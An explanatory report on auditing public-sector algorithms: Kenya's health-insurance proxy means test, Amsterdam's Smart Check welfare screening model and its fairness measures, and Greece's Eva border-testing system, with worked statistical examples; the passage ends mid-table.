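In Kenya, 83% of the workforce is in the informal economy and has no reliable income records, according to *Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026). The Social Health Authority, which runs public health insurance, therefore predicts what informal workers' households earn from facts such as roof material and toilet type. Britain can recalculate a benefit every month because employers report what they pay. The Kenyan authority uses a model fitted to data, whose weights then stay fixed. The model calculates what a household has to pay, whereas DWP's model for advances only picks cases for an official to check.

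The authority replaced an older insurance fund in October 2024. Only about a quarter of Kenyans had health cover by 2023, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026), and most of those who did had formal jobs. Informal workers could join the old fund voluntarily for a flat 500 shillings a month. Registration is now compulsory, and the premium is supposed to depend on income.

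### From a roof to a bill

Under the *Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024* (Kenya Gazette, 2024), a household without a salary pays 2.75% of its income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month (about US$2.30). A "means testing instrument" estimates this income. Salaried workers pay the same rate through monthly deductions, but other households owe a year's premium at once. The instrument also identifies households too poor to pay, whose premiums the national or county government covers. An overestimate can therefore raise a household's bill and disqualify it from the subsidy.

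The instrument is a proxy means test, which estimates how well off a household is from things an interviewer can see or easily ask about. The economist Margaret Grosh helped formalise the method at the World Bank in the mid-1990s, for countries where few people have tax records. Statisticians start with a survey of the spending and living conditions of thousands of households. They work out which conditions go with higher spending, then use them to estimate spending for households where nobody has measured it. They usually predict consumption, the value of everything a household uses, because people report it more accurately than income.

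Kenya's version uses a 2021 survey of 17,000 households and 43 facts about each one, from the sex of the household head to ownership of a radio. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes it as two linear regressions, one for urban households and one for rural ones. In simplified form, each looks like this:

log(consumption per person) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Each x is a fact, such as 1 for a home with electricity and 0 for one without, and each b is the weight the regression gives it. The number of rooms may have a larger weight in a town than in a village. The logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the fit. The authority has to reverse the logarithm and convert the figure from one person to the whole household before it can charge 2.75%.

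Community health promoters, who are government volunteers, help people fill in the questionnaire on a phone, and the premium appears when the form is complete. Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living in Nairobi, answered the questions at a public hospital after badly breaking her leg. The system set her premium at 650 shillings a month, so she needed 7,800 for the year. Her friends raised less than half of that. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later, according to The Elephant, which published the full text of the investigation by Mukami and colleagues.

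### Rebuilding the model from outside

The news organisations Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published that investigation on 4 May 2026. They had no access to the authority's software, so they built a copy.

The formula the government published in March 2024 referred only to "household-specific and individual-specific indicators", without listing them. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked the authority for the variables and weights under Kenya's Access to Information Act. The authority did not acknowledge the request until the Ombudsman ordered it to respond. In November it sent ten pages that named the survey, the variables and the type of regression, but left out the weights.

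Anyone with the same data and method can estimate the missing weights again. The reporters obtained the survey from the national statistics bureau, matched each variable to a question and separated urban from rural households. They fitted each regression to 80% of the households, then compared the model's predictions for the other 20% with the consumption that the bureau had calculated. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the text, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

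A replica is better for testing the method than for checking a particular premium. The authority may have cleaned the data differently or adjusted the predictions afterwards, so the real premiums may differ. Trained interviewers also collected the survey answers, while applicants fill in their own forms and may leave out assets such as a fridge. The authority says it tries to prevent this by taking some answers from government databases. Auditors can examine the system itself when an agency cooperates, as Amsterdam did when it tried to build a fair screening model.

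Lighthouse Reports checked its results against a working paper that used the same survey, and found that the two models explained similar shares of the variation in consumption. The paper was probably *Social protection in Kenya*, by Ng'ang'a and Khaoya (2025), since David Khaoya helped to develop the authority's test. The publisher withdrew it in May 2026 at its authors' request, without giving a reason, so it is now weak evidence. Its abstract had reported that a slightly different kind of regression missed 25.9% of the poorest 40% of households, a much smaller share than the replica missed.

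### Who gets the wrong premium

The model detects real differences in wealth, but it leaves much of the variation in consumption unexplained. R-squared, the share explained, was 0.66 for the urban regression and 0.46 for the rural one. Lighthouse Reports notes that other countries' proxy tests have similar values.

The errors were worst among the poorest and richest households. The model overpredicted consumption for 80% of the poorest and was correct for 16%, while it underpredicted for more than 60% of the richest. It also wrongly placed 39% of the poorest 40% of households above that group, which is an exclusion error. This is much better than choosing 40% of households at random, which would miss 60% of that group, but the model still missed more than half of the poorest quarter.

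In Murang'a County, for example, an elderly farmer and his wife told surveyors that they sometimes skipped meals. They had a covered toilet and a radio, and he had completed a year of vocational school, all of which raised their predicted income. Under the replica, their premium would be more than two and a half times the right amount.

The same mechanism produces differences between groups. Households with electricity are less often poor, so having it raises a household's predicted income, and a poor household with electricity is more likely to appear well off. The replica also more often missed poor households that were mostly female, lived in richer counties or had a head who had finished secondary school.

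A bias audit could easily miss this disparity. When a regression includes a yes-or-no fact such as electricity, fitting makes the average error zero both for households that have it and for those that don't, at least in logarithms and in the data used for fitting. An auditor who compared only those averages would conclude that the model treats both groups alike. The disparity appears when the auditor compares the average errors for just the poor households in each group.

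### Why the poorest look richer than they are

A linear regression pulls its predictions towards the average. Write y for a household's true log consumption and ŷ for the prediction. The usual fitting method, least squares, chooses weights that leave no correlation between the predictions and the errors. The covariance of ŷ and y therefore equals the variance of ŷ, which is R² times the variance of y. Dividing that covariance by the variance of y gives the slope of the line that relates predictions to true values, so the slope is R²:

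average ŷ = mean + R² × (y − mean)

A household two standard deviations below the mean is therefore predicted, on average, to be only 0.92 (2 × 0.46) standard deviations below it if rural, and 1.32 if urban. Predictions for rich households shift towards the mean by the same proportion.

Reversing the logarithm expresses the rule in shillings. If M is the income of a typical household, the typical prediction for a household of the same size is M × (income ÷ M)^R². The table uses the rural value of R² and an invented M of 20,000 shillings a month.

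| True monthly income | Typical prediction | Correct premium | Premium charged | Share of income charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 11,495 | 300 (the minimum) | 316 | 5.3% |
| 12,000 | 15,812 | 330 | 435 | 3.6% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 550 | 550 | 2.75% |
| 40,000 | 27,511 | 1,100 | 757 | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 41,933 | 2,750 | 1,153 | 1.2% |

The law sets one rate for everyone, but because premiums are based on predicted income, the share of income that households actually pay falls as income rises. Many households fare worse than the typical household. If the model predicts 20,000 shillings a month for a household that earns 12,000, the household pays 550 a month instead of 330, or 4.6% of its income. Over a year the difference is 2,640 shillings, nearly a week's income.

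Officials could easily miss this pattern in their own data. Among households with a predicted income of 20,000 shillings, true incomes are scattered roughly evenly above and below that figure, so the model looks accurate. To see the overcharging, officials would have to sort households by true income, which the authority doesn't know.

Dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by R² would spread the predictions back out and make them right on average at every income, but it would also magnify the random errors. In the rural model, the typical error would grow from 0.73 to 1.08 standard deviations, which is worse than predicting the same income for everybody. To predict income more accurately, the authority needs information that distinguishes poor households from others more reliably than roofing and radio ownership do.

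### A good fit to the wrong target

The regulations' stated purpose includes access to the highest attainable standard of health care. The health ministry lists equitable access and protection from high medical expenses among the system's aims, according to allAfrica's *How SHA Works* (2026). Least squares has the narrower objective of minimising the total squared error in log consumption across all households, so an overestimate for a farmhand counts the same as an equal underestimate for a landlord.

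The landlord's underpayment costs the insurance pool some money, while the farmhand may lose cover altogether. In November 2026 President William Ruto praised the scheme for paying a small-scale farmer's 966,000-shilling bill for a kidney transplant. Her premium was 840 shillings a month, or 10,080 a year, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). A farmer priced out of the scheme by a few hundred shillings a month would have faced the whole bill. A misalignment audit would therefore need to measure both how closely the model predicts consumption and how many poor households go without cover because of the premium.

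Khaoya, who worked on the early design for a consultancy advising the ministry, told the reporters that the government knew about the trade-off and chose to assess rich households correctly, even if that meant overcharging more poor ones. He reasoned that a rich person who is billed too little will never report it, while a poor person who is billed too much can appeal. Plain least squares treats overestimates and underestimates equally, so any such preference would have to come from another step, such as the choice of cut-offs, which the replica may not reproduce.

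Relying on appeals makes the people with the least time and money responsible for correcting errors. It also brings back the original problem, because an applicant without a payslip has little proof of a low income. Florence Atieno struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, and Lighthouse Reports says the automated appeal line rejected her appeal without giving a reason.

An engineer told the reporters that the government had also asked whether the model could have "a higher yield". Higher premiums may not raise more money if people can choose not to pay. Charging 550 shillings instead of 330 does so only if more than 60% of the people who would have paid 330 still pay. By the end of March 2026, the scheme had 16.81 million principal members, including 12.6 million informal workers, but only 4.78 million members were actively contributing. If all 4.2 million formal workers were among them,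 only about 5% of informal members were paying. This does not prove that the model set premiums too high for the rest, since people also don't pay because they distrust the scheme or cannot pay a year in advance.

### The consultants' fixes

The consultancy IDinsight evaluated the model for the authority and delivered its report at the end of September 2024, days before the launch. It called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey contained too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and Kenya had been through several economic shocks since the interviews. IDinsight warned that the system was "highly likely to miscalculate" contributions without new data.

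No new national survey was available, so IDinsight proposed adjustments. A first model would sort households into low, middle and high incomes, using fewer facts about assets and family members. Further models would then place each household in a narrower band. Fixed rules would override some results, for example by placing any household whose head was retired, a housewife or unemployed in the 5,000 to 10,000 shilling band. IDinsight estimated a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households, but did not guarantee that the model as a whole would improve. It also asked for a way to contest unfair predictions.

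When Lighthouse Reports added these changes to its copy, the share of correct classifications fell from 54% to 47%. Some households that should have paid the minimum of 300 shillings got bills of 800 or more. Several features of the design are likely causes. A household that the first model puts in the wrong group cannot return to the right one later, so if each stage were right 70% of the time, only 49% of households would end up in the correct band. Removing facts leaves the first model with less information. The fixed rules also put a retired couple with no income in the same band as a retired couple with a good pension, by moving the first couple up and the second down.

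The two results may both be right. IDinsight had collected newer data, while Lighthouse Reports tested the changes on the 2021 survey. Adjustments that suited Kenyan households in 2024 might well look worse on older data. Only a new survey with accurate spending figures could show which model works better now.

It is also unclear which model the authority uses. IDinsight delivered its code before the launch, but the authority told the reporters in November 2025 that it was using the original regression. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told the Nation newspaper that officials had quietly abandoned the formula. An official auditor would first have to establish which version produced each bill, and a right to access the model would make that much easier.

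### The authority's defence

The authority answered the investigation on 6 May. Its strongest argument is that the old fund took a larger share of income from the poor. An informal worker earning 10,000 shillings a month paid 500, or 5%, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17%. Nairobi Leo quotes the authority saying that this system "was punishing the poor for being poor". With accurate predictions, the new rate would be a clear improvement. But if the model predicts an income of 20,000 shillings for a household that earns 12,000, that household pays 4.6% of its income, slightly more than the 4.2% it would have paid under the old flat fee. Even with a perfect prediction, the 300-shilling minimum exceeds 2.75% of income for anyone earning less than about 10,900 shillings a month.

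The authority also published the bills it had calculated for informal households, which Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*.

| Monthly premium in shillings | Share of households |
|---|---|
| 300–500 | 45% |
| 501–850 | 47% |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% |
| Above 3,500 | 0.4% |

The authority argues from these figures that it mostly places households in low bands. But a model that predicted everyone's income to be closer to the middle than it is would also produce them, so they don't show whether the bills are right. More than half of the households have premiums above the old 500-shilling fee, and some of them should, because they earn more.

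It is hard to tell from a premium alone whether a household is being overcharged. A health promoter who works in poor parts of Nairobi said that most people she registers get a premium of 650 shillings, and the investigation puts this at 10% or more of income for those below the poverty line. That estimate may be right for someone living alone, but it is too high for many families. The urban poverty line of 7,193 shillings appears to apply to each person, since the model predicts consumption per person. Four adults living exactly on the line would have 28,772 shillings between them. A premium of 650 shillings would take 2.3% of that, which is less than the 791 shillings the law requires. The legal rate can therefore be a burden on poor families even when the prediction is right, unless the government pays for them.

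A more technical reply is that the authority groups similar households and charges the lowest rate in each group, to allow for errors in the estimates. The replica may lack this step, and adding it would reduce some of the overcharges it found. However, 650 shillings is not the bottom of any band in the published table, so the groups used for charging must be narrower and the discount small. Lowering everyone's estimate would also cut the bills of rich households whose premiums are already too low. The authority would have to reduce the estimate by 40% to match the true income of the household in the earlier example.

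It is hard to charge richer people more without estimating income in some way. IPF Global (2025) makes this point when discussing how to enrol informal workers, and adds that voluntary insurance has struggled to attract them in other countries too. Other ways of identifying poor households also have faults. Kenya's earlier subsidy programme relied partly on village elders and health volunteers, and KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?* found that local politicians sometimes influenced the lists to reward supporters. A formula is harder for politicians to influence. Lighthouse Reports cites studies in which proxy tests identified poor households more accurately than communities did. However, it also cites a report for the Australian aid agency in which such tests missed between 44% and 71% of poor households in four countries.

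KEMRI-Wellcome suggests combining a standard electronic test with checks by community members. Health promoters already visit many of these homes, so they could flag a premium that looks unaffordable before the family has to pay it. A second official could review a sample of those flags to discourage favouritism. The government could also cover whole groups, such as residents of drought-prone areas, though this would subsidise some people who could pay. Any of these measures would protect some of the households whose incomes the model will inevitably predict wrongly.

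### Since May 2026

The authority has promised to keep refining the tool as it gathers more household data, according to Nyambura (2026) in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*. It has also promised faster appeals and clearer premium decisions, and it lets people pay in instalments. Instalments would have helped Nduta with the 7,800 shillings she needed at the hospital, but they would not have lowered her premium of 650 shillings a month.

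In late November, Africa Check still described a rate of 2.75%, a minimum of 300 shillings and a questionnaire that estimates income. By then, registration had risen from 30.13 million at the end of March to 33.7 million. Ruto cited the growth as evidence that families were better protected, but many registered people have no active cover. In August, Kahenda put the number of people paying at 5 million in *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*.

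New registrations alone will not correct the model, because the form records things like roofs and radios but not what the household spends. The authority could commission the statistics bureau to measure consumption in a random sample of a few thousand registered households, including some that have stopped paying, and compare the results with their actual bills. This would test the model together with any discounts and corrections, and provide newer data for fitting the next version.

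## Amsterdam's attempt to build and test a fair screening model

Kenya's health authority launched its income model days after consultants had called it unfair to poor households. Amsterdam was more cautious with Smart Check, a machine-learning model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias on past applications, corrected the bias it found and tried the corrected model on new applicants in the summer of 2023. Different biases then appeared, and the city abandoned the model.

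Few governments test their models as much as Amsterdam did. Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### What the model decided

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first look. It flagged applications for investigation but did not decide who received benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, after a flag one official still had to check that the case was worth investigating,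 another had to investigate it and a third had to decide on the benefit.

An investigation could delay money that an applicant needed, and more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find real errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

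The city's data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. In its simplest form:

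log-odds of "worth investigating" = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

A last step converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, and the city sent any application above 0.56 for investigation. Anyone can plot the curves and see, for instance, how much a third address adds to a score. But the curves do not show which groups the model flags wrongly, because several neutral-looking features can together correlate with nationality. The city had to count errors for each group to find that out.

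### Four ways to count the errors

The city first had to choose which groups to compare. It compared applicants by characteristics such as gender, age and nationality, but a spokesperson later said that it had not looked at whether they had children. Lighthouse Reports checked this and found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people.

The city then had to choose a measure. The table lists four, with the results for the first version of the model. "Wrongly flagged" means the model flagged an application that did not warrant an investigation.

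| Measure | How to calculate it | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ people with nothing to find | 43.88% | 25.86% |

On three of the measures, the model appeared to treat non-Dutch applicants worse, but the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants. Britain's model for benefit advances had similarly mixed results for foreign nationals.

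Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered a measure of the model's efficiency and a poor guide to the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The city's measure is also easier to calculate. An auditor can work it out from the flagged cases and the total number of applicants, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many unflagged applicants had nothing for an investigation to find. For those applicants, Amsterdam relied on its caseworkers' view that no investigation was necessary. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns that agencies cannot reliably estimate false positive rates if they know the truth only about people they have investigated.

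A voluntary Dutch guideline published in June 2026 instead includes statistical parity among its minimum requirements, according to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026). If 10% of the population has a migration background, roughly 10% of the people an algorithm selects should have one too, and an agency must justify or correct a large deviation. Under this guideline, Amsterdam would have had to justify flagging 53% of one group and 35% of the other. Weerts adds that the comparison must use the right population, which here would be welfare applicants, not all city residents.

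### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The false positive share and the false positive rate count the same wrongly flagged people but divide by different totals. Dividing the first by the second therefore gives the proportion of each group with nothing to find:

- Non-Dutch: 17.68 ÷ 43.88 = 40%
- Dutch: 13.70 ÷ 25.86 = 53%

The rest, about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants, counted as worth investigating. These base rates are not fraud rates, and they are far higher than the roughly 7% of people whom caseworkers flagged in the ordinary process. They are closer to the rate in the training data, in which more than half the cases were labelled "investigation worthy".

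The same relationship shows why the measures conflict:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Two groups with different base rates cannot have both the same false positive share and the same false positive rate, unless the model wrongly flags nobody. If the city had met its target exactly and wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group, the false positive rate among applicants whose papers were in order would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants (13.70 ÷ 40.3) and 26% for Dutch ones.

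The other three measures can be equal at the same time. If the model flagged 40% of each group and a third of the flags in each group were wrong, the false positive share would be 13.3% for both, but the false positive rates would be 33% and 25%.

A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, although unequal base rates rule out equality on all four measures. A perfect model would have no false positives in either group, and the groups would differ only in the share flagged, at 60% and 47%. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. The trade-off is hardest to avoid when designers move flags from one group to another without improving the predictions.

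### The test on past applications

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

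The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before automating a task. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, the city could have measured the model's bias but not whether using the model would be worse than relying on caseworkers.

To correct the bias by nationality, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. Suppose, for example, that the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them with that label.

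| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to rely on features that track nationality. The weighting worked on the city's measure, as the two groups' false positive shares became almost the same. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city was not checking.

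Weerts criticises this kind of correction because it ignores the cause of the difference. If caseworkers labelled some foreign applicants unfairly, reweighting reduces the influence of all such cases without identifying which labels were wrong. If some groups sent in incomplete papers more often, clearer instructions might help more. None of the 14 data professionals she interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector used such methods.

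Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, raised another problem, which was that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testing every such subgroup quickly becomes impractical. Two genders, two nationality groups, four age bands and three kinds of parental status make 48 combinations. The live trial covered nearly 1,600 applications, or an average of about 33 per combination, too few to measure error rates with any precision.

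### The live trial

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on incoming applications. (The city's register entry gives April to July.) The trial was supposed to show whether the model was free of bias and whether it chose cases better than caseworkers did. In internal tests, the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but in the trial it led to more of them. It was also barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. That failure alone would have counted against the model in a misalignment audit. The biases had also reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

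Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The Pulitzer Center article says they did, but Lighthouse Reports' methodology says the model fully replaced their screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If there was no parallel screening, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the model and how much from a different set of applicants.

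The cut-off score probably explains the extra investigations. About half the cases in the model's training data were worth investigating. Suppose that only 7% of live applications were, and that nothing else had changed. Odds of 0.56 to 0.44 in the training data, or 1.27, would then be 1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93), or about 0.096, which is a probability of only 9%. To flag people with a real probability of 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cut-off was too low and says the city could easily have raised it.

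The bias may have changed direction because the reweighting overcorrected; a low threshold does not explain the change. The reweighting raised the scores of applicants who resembled Western nationals in the training data, and would have raised them too much if the original difference was smaller among new applicants. Overcorrection explains the result for women less well, because the city had not reweighted by gender.

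The labels may also be responsible. The city admitted that deciding what was "investigation worthy" involved subjective judgement, so the officials who assessed flags in 2023 may have applied a different standard from those whose decisions trained the model. The city could have tested this by having several officials assess the same files independently, although Weerts notes that agencies sometimes find repeat checks impractical.

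Part of the reversal could be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (80 of 800), a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 of 800. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.1 points at 95% confidence, so the true difference could be zero. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points, slightly more than the margin of 4.1. The city therefore had good reason to worry, though it could be less sure that the bias had reversed.

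### Should the city have tried it at all?

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the trial, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the trial in late November 2023. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte.

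On a favourable reading, the audit worked, because the city measured what it had said it would and stopped before the model had screened many people. But the reweighted model had looked fair when tested on past applications, and the city discovered otherwise only when a flag could lead to a real investigation. It could first have run the model silently on new applications, leaving caseworkers to choose whom to investigate, and asked experts to review the model's flags without consequences for applicants, as they had in 2022.

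The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients and advocates, opposed holding a trial at all. After hearing its objections, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop, because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on them was disproportionate. The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved.

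The city's later account, in openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but omits its request to stop. In January 2024 the elected city council abolished the Participation Council. The municipality's stated reason was that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check.

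De Zwart objects to more than the error rates. He doubts that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Neither better accuracy nor equal false positive shares would answer this objection. The trial's results cannot settle the question, since someone who accepts statistical screening in principle could conclude from them that Amsterdam only needed better data and a higher threshold.

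Applicants still faced an unfair process after the city rejected the model, because it went back to caseworkers who, by its own count, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, says that a second official checks every decision on an application and that staff can take training on prejudice. It does not say that anyone checks whether women are still needlessly investigated more often. The city could repeat its count of caseworkers' false positives every year, with or without a model.

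De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false positive would then lead to little more than an unnecessary letter. Auditors would have to focus more on false negatives.

### Auditing without seeing the records

Lighthouse Reports asked the city for its documents, code and data in January 2023, while the model was still in development. The city quickly released the code and documentation, and later several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports had spent two years seeking the equivalent material in Rotterdam. Because the journalists had the Amsterdam model itself, they could use it to score invented applicants and did not have to build a replica, which they later had to do in Kenya.

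The journalists still needed to know what happened to real applicants, but European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records. So they wrote the tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says this arrangement was, to its knowledge, the first of its kind. The totals covered eight ways of grouping applicants, three sets of data (training and test cases, past applications and the live trial) and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists could use these totals to calculate all four fairness measures and trace how each changed.

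The journalists had to trust the city to run the tests honestly. They saw no sign of invented numbers, and their results largely agreed with the city's unpublished reports. More worryingly, the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases. If some cases used for training end up in the test set, a model looks more accurate than it is. The figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. The city could have avoided these problems by saving a fixed copy of the data, code and model for each test.

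With only totals, an auditor who sees a gap for women also cannot look at individual files to find out why, and has to ask the city to run another test for each possible explanation. Auditors can learn more when they have the individual decisions. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a working public employment system, used five years of real decisions to examine disparities at successive stages of recruitment. It notes that such evaluations of deployed public systems are still rare.

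Having a third party run the tests would reduce the need to trust the agency. Weerts describes the Selectiviteitsscan, a tool from the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis that lets public bodies test algorithms this way without seeing sensitive personal data. It could also help test for bias on characteristics that a city does not record, such as migration background. But even national statistics do not cover religion or sexual orientation, so auditors would need another way to test for those.

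## Border testing in Greece and donor lungs in the United States: priorities that change with the data

Amsterdam's screening model stayed the same throughout its live trial, so the city could run it again later on the same cases. Eva, the system Greece used at its borders in the summer of 2020, revised its choice of travellers to test for COVID-19 every day. The American network that allocates donor lungs also re-ranks people constantly, but it uses a published formula whose weights change only when its board votes to change them.

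Eva used reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by learning from the results of earlier ones. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a 2025 review, found that few such systems had solved large-scale problems in practice, and named Eva as one that had.

### How Eva divided the tests

*Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes how Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built Eva with the Greek government. Eva ran from 6 August to 30 October 2020. In August and September it processed about 42,000 households a day, but Greece could do only about 5,400 tests, enough for roughly one arrival in six.

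At least 24 hours before arrival, each household submitted a form giving its origin, age groups, genders and destination. Eva sorted travellers into groups, mostly by country, and estimated the infection rate in each group from test results from the previous two weeks. At the start of each day, it set how many people from each group to test at each port of entry. Laboratories returned the results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them to update its estimates.

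Infections were rare, at about 2 in 1,000 travellers, and some countries sent few people. One positive test among 20 travellers would suggest a rate of 5%, which is almost certainly wrong. Eva therefore combined each group's results with a prior, a starting estimate equal to the average rate across all groups:

revised estimate = (S × prior + positive tests) ÷ (S + tests)

S is the weight given to the prior, measured in tests. Eva calculated both the prior and S from recent data. The table uses invented results with a prior of 0.2% and an S of 500, so the prior counts as much as one positive in 500 tests.

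| Country | Tests | Positives | Raw rate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 12 | 0.60% | 0.52% |
| B | 100 | 1 | 1.00% | 0.33% |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0.19% |

Country B has the highest raw rate, but only because one person tested positive, so the formula ranks it below A. Country C's estimate has hardly moved from the prior, and its true rate could be much higher, but nobody would find out if Eva tested only travellers from A. If Eva tests 80 more people from C and two are positive, the estimate becomes (1 + 2) ÷ (500 + 100), or 0.5%, and C is then almost as high a priority as A.

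Tests like those 80 are called exploration. To decide how many to do, Eva gave each group a score that combined its estimated infection rate with a bonus for uncertainty, and assigned the next test to the group with the highest score. Because results were delayed, Eva could have assigned hundreds of tests to the same little-known group before the first results arrived. The designers therefore made the bonus shrink as soon as Eva assigned a test. They recalculated one day's tests without this correction and found that Eva would have tested more than half the arrivals from a country with an estimated 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. With the correction, it tested nearly everyone from the second country.

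### What officials saw and decided

Officials were on the loop, using dashboards that showed each group's estimated infection rate, the uncertainty around it and the number of tests Eva had assigned. They still made the larger decisions, such as whether to impose stricter travel rules on a country and where in Greece to send mobile testing units. Some of the designers' partners at first thought exploration tests were wasteful. The charts helped to persuade them otherwise by showing which low estimates had a wide range of uncertainty, meaning that the group's true infection rate might be high.

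Officials could also check the formula against common sense, since another positive test from one country should not make an unrelated country look safer. The designers tried gradient boosting, a more complex machine-learning method, and added one invented positive case to more than 67,000 real records. The changes in other countries' estimates ranged from an 81% fall to a 504% rise. The estimate that fell by 81% had started above 3%, high enough to justify discussing new travel rules. An official watching these estimates could not have told a real change from an artefact of the method.

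### What random testing would have found

Bastani and colleagues estimate that in August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. After the peak season the figure fell to 1.36. They also compared Eva with three rules that tested travellers according to public figures for their home country: cases per head, deaths per head, or the share of tests that were positive. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these rules in the peak months, but only 1.09 to 1.14 times as many afterwards. These rules are a more demanding comparison than random testing because they would have needed much the same forms and computers as Eva. Eva's advantage probably shrank in October because fewer people were arriving, so the tests covered a larger share of them and the choice of whom to test mattered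 less.

Greece could not apply two policies to the same travellers, so these figures come from modelled scenarios, as Exemplars in Global Health notes. The design paper leaves the calculation to the team's companion article. A standard method is to weight each test result according to how likely that traveller was to be tested. The following example applies this method to an invented day.

| Group | Arrivals | Tested | Positives | Estimated infections |
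|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 900 | 9 | 10 |
| Low risk | 9,000 | 800 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,700 | 10 | 21 |

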